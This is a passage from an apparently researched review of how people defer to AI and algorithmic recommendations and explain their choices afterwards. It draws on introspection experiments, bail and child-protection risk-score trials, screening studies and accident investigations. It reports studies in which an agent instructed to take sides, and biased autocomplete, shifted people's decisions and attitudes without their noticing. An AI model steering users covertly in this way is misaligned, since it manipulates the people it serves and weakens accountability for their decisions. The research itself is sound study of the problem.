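The trial used a single task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take sides. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. A second Phoenix (凤凰网) report, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But with 50 people, the trial could have missed a moderate effect of any of these. An agronomist with firm views on how to measure yield might have resisted the agent more.

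### Older evidence from psychology

Long before there were AI agents, psychologists found that the reasons people give for a decision can differ from its causes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

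Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer the causes of their choices from everyday theories instead of observing them. In those theories, knit and sheerness are more plausible reasons for choosing a pair of stockings than position is. An outsider with the same theories would give much the same explanation. If that is right, questioning the radiologist about a recall may reveal little that another radiologist couldn't have guessed without being there.

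In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some rounds the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

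Unlike the previous two experiments, *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Northcraft and Neale, 1987) tested experts, comparing estate agents with students. Both groups valued a real house after reading an information pack in which the researchers varied the listing price. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman measures the effect by dividing the difference in valuations by the difference in listing prices. This gave 41% for the estate agents and 48% for the students, so raising the listing price by $10,000 raised the agents' valuations by about $4,100.

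*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which a property's listing price swayed students and estate agents to a similar degree. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and insisted that they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. This is awkward for investigators because a court or hospital would be more inclined to accept the experts' account, even though it was less accurate.

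Requarth distinguishes between noticing that a suggestion is wrong and noticing that one's sense of the problem has shifted. Expertise helps with the first. A radiologist can reject a mark on a pacemaker, but may not notice that the classifier's other marks have changed which parts of the scan seem worth examining. Requarth also describes a 2026 study in *Science Advances* in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the views the suggestions favoured, and most didn't notice. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference.

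### Objections, and cases where people get it right

A well-known weakness of the stocking experiment is that position may not have directly caused anyone's choice, as Newell and Shanks point out in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review from 2014. If the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and, finding no real difference, tended to prefer the last pair they handled, position would matter only because it set the order. A shopper who denied being swayed by position would then be partly right.

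Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that participants in such experiments can't know what they are asked to report. The effect of position shows up only when one compares many shoppers, and each shopper saw only one table. Likewise, each of the 50 analysts met an agent with one set of leanings and couldn't see the other, so it would be unfair to expect them to report the coin flip. But they did know that the agent had made a recommendation, and 85% of them didn't mention it.

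The choice blindness experiments are open to a different objection, because the experimenter's question contained a false premise. They are strong evidence that people can justify a choice they never made without noticing anything odd about their reasons, but they don't show how often ordinary justifications are wrong when nobody has swapped the photographs.

Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to the word "bias". In an experiment he discusses, workers learned from the researchers and from practice rounds that an AI was about 85% accurate. The researchers then reversed eight of its 36 predictions in the test, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to mislead them. His argument also applies to some extent to the analyst trial, where the agent was capable, either option was defensible, and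 deferring to the agent did not reduce quality. But the argument defends only the analysts' choices, not their accounts of those choices, since a person can defer sensibly and still not report it.

People sometimes report their reasons accurately, and Nisbett and Wilson expected this when the real cause is also the obvious one. Nisbett and Bellows (1977) asked students to judge a job applicant from a file and to say which facts had affected their judgements. The students were wrong about what had affected most of their judgements, but very accurate about what had affected their view of the applicant's intelligence. Outsiders who had not read the file were just as accurate about intelligence, because it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent.

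Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, report that people can know more about their own decisions than an outsider does. They used people's choices between options with several features to infer how much weight each person gave to each feature, then compared this with the weights the person reported. The reports matched the choices fairly well, and better than observers' guesses did. The task favoured accurate reports because all the features were in view, and it involved no machine. A radiologist comparing two visible findings on a scan may be in a similar position, but would find it harder to report the effect of a mark that appeared before they had looked at anything.

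What people can report also depends on when they are asked. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud during a task can report what they are thinking, whereas those who explain themselves later have to reconstruct it. A recording of an analyst thinking aloud would show when they read the agent's advice and changed their mind, but not influences they didn't notice.

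Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option. Asking first may not make people more independent. The analysts who had already taken a position abandoned it in 60% of disagreements, and answering first did not protect the physicians in the heart-sound experiment of Schlicker and colleagues. A written first opinion would still help explain the decision, because anyone could compare it with the final one and see what changed after the machine gave its view.

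### Explanations from the machine

Several of the researchers behind the Marvin game tested whether an AI's explanations help people follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, as designers often hope (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). People judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Showing the AI's confidence improved the results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

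Later work suggests that the benefit depends on whether an explanation makes the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept its wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier. They had little effect when checking was already easy. *In Search of Verifiability*, a review of the experiments by Fok and Weld, similarly argues that most explanations don't let people verify the answer, which would account for the many disappointing results. Feedback also helps people check answers, which may be why explanations worked better with feedback in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues.

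*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent with security analysts who sort emails that users have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate than the control group's, and found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The agent's explanations of its verdicts and the order in which it presented the emails both contributed significantly to the gains. When an explanation points to a forged address or a misleading link, an analyst can check it by looking at the email. The trial covers one product and was run by a researcher at the company that sells it, so it is better evidence that explanations can help than of how much they usually do.

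In the Anthropic trial, the agent gave analysts honest reasons for every option it favoured but seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Checking could not have exposed an error, because both options were defensible. In such decisions, a one-sided explanation acts as advocacy for one option. It also supplies the wording the person later uses to justify the choice, so a machine that explains itself fluently can make its influence harder to detect in what the person says.

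### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

If people explain their own decisions so unreliably, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued that asking for an algorithm's complete inner workings applies a double standard. When a judge explains a sentence, we accept an account in terms of beliefs and aims, without asking for the state of the judge's neurons. They argued that an algorithm should have to provide the same kind of account.

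*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defended a double standard under which some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. It applied this argument to automated transport. Thousands of self-driving cars may run the same software, so a flaw in it recurs in every one of them, whereas one driver's odd habit affects only that driver's trips. Explaining a car's behavior by its aims ("it was trying to avoid the cyclist") won't help an engineer find the flaw. People can also interpret another driver's reasons from their own experience of driving, which they can't safely do with a program.

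*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) concluded that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An employer accused of discrimination can always offer a respectable reason for rejecting an applicant, and may sincerely believe it. With an algorithm, an auditor can change one detail of the application, rerun it and see whether the result changes. But the law must require firms to keep the training data and disclose what the algorithm was built to predict, because without that access an algorithm can be as opaque as the employer.

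The experiments support Kleinberg and colleagues on this last point. A test that changes one input yields a causal explanation, while an interview may not, even if the person answers sincerely. But the dispute treats the person and the machine as alternatives, which leaves out combined systems. If a regulator accepts ordinary reasons from people and demands causal evidence only from machines, an organisation can meet the easier standard by having a person sign the machine's recommendation. The reasons that person gives may then be the machine's arguments, as most of the analysts' reasons were.

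Auditing the algorithm alone would not close this gap, because an audit shows how the recommendation depends on the data but not how the person's decision depends on the recommendation. The analyst trial measured this second dependence with a coin flip. A hospital could do the same by randomly choosing which stored scans carry the classifier's mark. For a patient who asks why she was recalled, the results would give only the probability that she was recalled because of the mark.

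## Studies of systems in real use

Several courts and child-protection agencies have randomly hidden a tool's risk scores from some of its users in real cases, and others have introduced scores in ways that allow a similar comparison. The results show how well a test of the tool alone would have predicted what happened when people used it.

In a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm decided which defendants to hold in jail before trial. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites the simulation's well-known forecast of up to 24% less crime with no increase in the jail population. But the simulation replaced the judge with the algorithm, and in real courts a judge receives the algorithm's score and then decides.

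### Judges with a risk score

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) compares the years before and after the change, using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The same law reformed other parts of the justice system, so a comparison over time can't show that the score caused all of these changes.

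Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* isolates the effect of the recommendation attached to the score, using a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges risk less from a mistake when they can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. Testing the score's accuracy would not reveal the recommendation's effect.

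In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, to divert low-risk offenders from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cutoff for recommending diversion with those just above it, since the two groups should otherwise be alike. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended it.

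Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They found no overall change in the incarceration of nonviolent offenders and no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges considered more than the risk of reoffending. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but judges traditionally treat it as a reason for mercy. Use of the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 15. A simulation that counts every release of a high-risk teenager as a prediction error will therefore overestimate the benefit of better predictions. In the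 published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

### The selective-labels problem

It is hard to tell whether judges are right to override a tool, because a court learns whether defendants miss hearings or commit new crimes only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

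Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again. A tool choosing 80 to release would have picked 70 of the same people and 10 whom the judge detained. If 9 of the shared 70 missed court or were arrested again, the tool's total would be between 9 and 19, because nobody can observe what the other 10 would have done. More data of this kind would not show whether the tool is better or worse than the judge.

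Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem by using differences between judges. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the duty rota assigned cases almost at random. Judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. A straight line through those points predicts 14% for a judge who releases all low-scoring defendants. The same rate applies to a tool that recommends releasing the whole group.

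Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate and found that 90% of judges did worse. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random. The other 10% beat the tool, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

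These results depend on the extrapolation. Without it, best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants put the share of judges who do worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%. But several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used randomisation instead. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on criminal history and age, and a local set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. The court's staff gave the judge this recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 of them. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misbehaves, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved. The second can't be observed directly, but

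people wrongly given cash bail = everyone who would have behaved − people released who did behave

The first term on the right is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same, on average, with and without the recommendation, so subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels it. Researchers can therefore tell from the trial whether the recommendation reduced errors without knowing how many there were.

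Showing the Dane County judge the tool's recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's errors. The tool alone would have made more errors than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, which seems to contradict what Angelova and colleagues found in the mid-Atlantic city. Much of the conflict probably comes from how the two studies measure error. In Dane County the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the unaided judge imposed it in 25%. Only 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so almost every additional cash bail counted as a mistake on that measure. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in harshness by comparing the tool and the judges at the same release rate. The two studies also involved different tools and judges, and a later paper by Grimon and Mills reports that the interim Dane County data come from a single judge.

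The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released without cash bail was 45% with the tool and 58% without it. But 28% of all defendants were arrested again with the tool and 27% without it, and no other outcome changed significantly.

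Griffin and colleagues suggest two tentative reasons. The scores separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in Dane County, which testing the scores alone on local records could have revealed beforehand. Bail also seemed to have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if given it, so better bail decisions could hardly have changed the outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of the joint decisions of judge and tool would not have revealed this.

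MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the tool, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. The county also changed other policies, so the study measures the effect of the whole reform, not just the tool. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes from the wider literature that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

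### Child protection

The best evidence that people add something a machine lacks comes from child-protection hotlines, where staff decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores each report from 1 to 20, and for a time a software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

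Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the paper that they had access to the correct family records and could take those into account. The fault was accidental and not randomly assigned, so the affected cases may have differed in other ways. It also corrupted facts that workers could look up. They might have done less well if the tool had weighed correct facts badly, because no record would have contradicted the score.

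Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) followed 11 call screeners who handled many reports both before and after the county introduced the tool. It found no significant change in how consistent the screeners' results were with one another, but with so few screeners, it could have missed a moderate change.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and could see a similar 1-to-20 score for a random half of households. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Given a child who later entered care and another who didn't, the first had the higher score about 76% of the time. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and the researchers measured harm from hospital records, which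 neither the tool nor the teams controlled.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams shifted investigations towards children who were being harmed, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Meeting notes suggest this happened because the score already summarized the family's history, so the teams talked more about matters outside it, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed.

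Someone who had tested only the tool would probably have predicted a benefit, but would have wrongly expected it to come from more investigations of high-scoring children. The overlap model would also have misled anyone who measured overlap by access to records. Workers could already look up nearly everything that went into the score, so the overlap would have seemed almost complete and the expected gain small. But they had little time to search the records in a short meeting, so overlap has to be measured by the evidence people actually use.

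The main result only just reaches statistical significance. The researchers had specified the six hospital measures in advance but not the index that combines them, and they had to adjust for family size because of a coding error. They also conclude that the teams with the score outperformed both the teams alone and the algorithm alone, which would be synergy. The comparison with the teams alone is experimental, but the comparison with the algorithm alone relies on estimates of what the algorithm would have done, because the county could not legally let it decide.

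A second trial found benefits from a different pattern of decisions. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The placements themselves could explain some of that fall, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the reported family. The hospital records used in Colorado are less open to this problem. Together, the trials suggest that giving staff a score can help, but a county adopting one could not predict from either trial which children its staff would treat differently.

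### Breast screening and colonoscopy

Screening programmes have produced the most predictable gains. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest score, with suspicious areas marked. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut the number of readings by 44%.

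Finding more cancers is a benefit only if they would have caused harm. A stronger test is how many cancers appear between screening rounds in women who were told their scans were clear. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference may be due to chance, but the result met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not materially worse. The trial used one AI system in one part of Sweden, so other programmes may get different results.

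The saving in readings was easy to predict because it follows from the rule for assigning scans and the share of scans that the software scores as high-risk, both of which a hospital can check on old images. The number of cancers found also depends on how radiologists respond to the marks.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) observed such responses in ordinary German screening, in a study of more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so the researchers adjusted statistically for differences between the two groups. The software also raised an alert when a radiologist had judged a scan normal but the software had classified it as suspicious. Radiologists rejected almost three-quarters of the 3,959 alerts, but those they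 accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In some laboratory studies, radiologists agreed with AI uncritically. Those in the German study may have been much more critical because the alert came after their own reading and appeared in only 1.5% of examinations.

Routine use may also change what doctors can do without the machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the video. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

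Bainbridge predicted this kind of loss for plant operators, and the 19 doctors were experienced. But nobody randomised the timing, and other things changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it arrived. If lost skill were the only change, the AI would probably have made up for more of it. The patients may also have been healthier in the second period, and the study can't separate either explanation from a loss of skill. A hospital could do so by randomly scheduling days without AI and tracking each doctor's results on those days for longer.

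### Job centres where almost nobody objected

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. An official interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software calculated a profile, which the official could change. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, reported that officials did so in 0.58% of cases.

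Anyone with the software and the answers can easily predict the decisions of such a system. The official's power to override, which is also central to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, had almost no visible effect on the outcomes. Explanations for the low override rate include officials' lack of time, fear of their supervisors' reaction, and belief that the computer was objective. The rate may also understate the officials' influence, because an official who wanted a different profile could record the answers differently, which would not be counted as an override. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

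### Why override rates differ

Within courts that use risk scores, some judges follow the recommendations most of the time and others only rarely (American Constitution Society, 2018). The differences between places are just as large. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a Utah trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the same tool that Dane County used. The tool recommended release without cash bail in roughly 65% of cases in both places, but the judges treated that advice very differently. The percentages below for Dane County and Utah are calculated from the published counts and shares.

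| Place | Judge had seen the advice? | Went against advice to be lenient | Went against advice to be strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dane County, bail | Yes | 11% | 48% |
| Dane County, bail | No | 15% | 57% |
| Utah, bail | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Utah, bail | No | 80% | 15% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Yes | 12% | Over half |
| Virginia, diversion from jail or prison | Yes | Over half | Not applicable |

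The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool, while the Dane County judge was more lenient. One possible reason is that the Utah judges decided from paper files, including the arresting officer's statement, and heard nothing from the defendant or a defence lawyer, whereas Dane County held a hearing with lawyers for both sides. The local rules for turning scores into recommendations also differ, so the tool's recommendations were not identical in the two places.

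Most of the disagreement between the judges and the tool existed before the judges saw any advice. A court could forecast its override rate fairly well by running the tool for a few months without showing judges the recommendations, then comparing these with the judges' decisions. In Utah, this method would have predicted that judges would override 80% of lenient recommendations, and they actually overrode 72%. The forecast requires both sets of decisions on the same cases, because the tool's accuracy and the judges' release rate are not enough. The method works here because the advice changed judges' decisions so little. It would have failed badly for the analysts in the Anthropic trial, who mostly adopted whatever the agent favoured.

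Incentives can change how much a judge relies on the same tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. An override rate measured in an election month would be a poor forecast of the rate for the rest of the year.

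Workload probably matters too, although none of these studies varied it at random. A Polish official facing a queue of applicants alone had little opportunity to question a profile. The Colorado teams discussed each family together, and the score reduced the work of searching the family's history. The score helped them most in complex cases, where people had more to add.

An override rate also doesn't show whether the overrides are good. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who did better than the tool and the judges who did worse overrode it about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups of judges could be told apart only by how the defendants later behaved.

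## Accident investigations

Court and hospital records mostly show how people and machines handle ordinary cases. Accident investigators study rare failures in much more detail, often with a second-by-second record of what the machine did and how people responded. Their reports are therefore good evidence about which of the designers' expectations failed. Causes are harder to establish, because investigators can't rerun an accident with one thing changed.

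### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. Both had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that adjusted the tail to push the nose down. It activated when a sensor showed the plane meeting the air at too steep an angle, and one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it.

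The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described both flights in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On the first, a Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots corrected this with switches on their control wheels, but about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few pushes.

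Boeing had designed MCAS to act again five seconds after a pilot used the electric trim switches if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. When a faulty sensor kept the reading high, the pilot's natural response of trimming the nose back up therefore led to MCAS pushing it down again.

Boeing expected pilots to recognise the movement, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes flipping two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. On that basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the tail as MCAS would but left out the shaking column and the speed and altitude alerts that a failed sensor would also cause. These pilots therefore had one clear problem to diagnose instead of the several that the accident pilots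 faced at once. Testing people and machines together can still give a misleading forecast if the test omits part of what people will experience.

In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported an earlier warning. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

Three crews met the same fault, and each responded differently. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same plane, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the switches too, but the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The flight data suggest that trim power was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

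NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the agency's report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. Those actions remain in dispute. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, attributed the faulty reading to electrical problems dating from the plane's manufacture. The NTSB replied that a bird had probably hit the sensor and that the crew's handling of the plane had contributed to the crash. The flight recorders preserved the order of events, but their data could not establish what caused the faulty reading or whether the crew's handling contributed to the crash.

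### The Patriot missile incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic request for identification, and the Tornado did not answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

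In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad and that the Tornado's descent fitted them. The crew had been trained mainly to recognise general threats, not to spot false alarms. The board also thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was about to change. It could not establish why the plane had not identified itself, but suspected an equipment fault.

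Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes an officer who saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile on the screen, though there was none, and ordered the launchers made ready. The officer had not ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it could fire by itself once the launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq. Operators had learned to trust the software, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If, for example, the computer had classified 99.9% of those sorties correctly and mistaken the rest for missiles, it would have produced 41 false warnings alongside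 the nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every warning would have been wrong 41 times out of 50.

Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote in 2007 that earlier tests had shown that the machine tended to misclassify aircraft. The army neither fixed the problem adequately nor told operators about it in training. Component tests had found the machine's errors, but the army had not worked out how a crew with a minute to decide would respond to them.

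### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then largely recovered. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint final report on 30 September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists that report among other documents.

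Investors were already worried about Europe's debts. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to passages of the joint report quoted by TraderPlanet. Earlier that year, the company had taken more than five hours to complete a similar sale, partly by hand, but this one took 20 minutes.

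Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, explains the regulators' account as a feedback loop in which selling raised the volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. Some of this volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Because the program's rule was to sell 9% of the volume, those trades would lead it to sell about 2,400 more contracts, even though the firms' combined holdings had barely increased.

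In a simplified model of the loop, each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in the next minute, as other firms pass it on, and the program responds by selling 0.09 × k more. The extra selling dies away if k is below about 11 and keeps growing if k is above that. The people who set the program to 9% did not control k, which depended on how other firms' programs would behave that afternoon, so testing the sales program alone could not have shown whether it was safe.

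The exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, and the price then began to recover, but trouble continued in individual shares. Many firms' programs had paused themselves, so staff had to decide whether to resume, and some firms withdrew from the market. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny or at $100,000. One lesson from the regulators' report, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), was that high trading volume does not reliably mean a market has enough willing buyers.

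CME Group (2010), which ran the E-Mini market, disputed the emphasis on the large sale, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. This objection is weakened by the program's design, because a program that follows volume at 9% will stay near that share however much trading it provokes. The exchange also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly. But a large part of the sale took place after prices had begun to recover, which is evidence against any account in which the sale alone drove the fall.

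Later studies assigned the blame differently. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified every trader and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. Trading in that way, they could not absorb so much selling. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) put more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line across markets.

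US authorities added another possible cause in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the next year. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) examined the order records and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They thought the state of the market and the way the fund company sold might have been enough to cause it.

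All these researchers had far better data than most accident investigators, because exchanges record every order. The records show who traded and when, but not how other traders would have acted without the large sale or without Sarao. To estimate that, researchers have to model how traders respond to one another, and they disagree about the model.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the 2010 flash crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) reported that their measure of one-sided trading rose before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) recalculated it and found that it peaked only afterward, which would make it useless as a warning.

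### A driverless car asks a person

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car but does not drive it. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus without hitting anyone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

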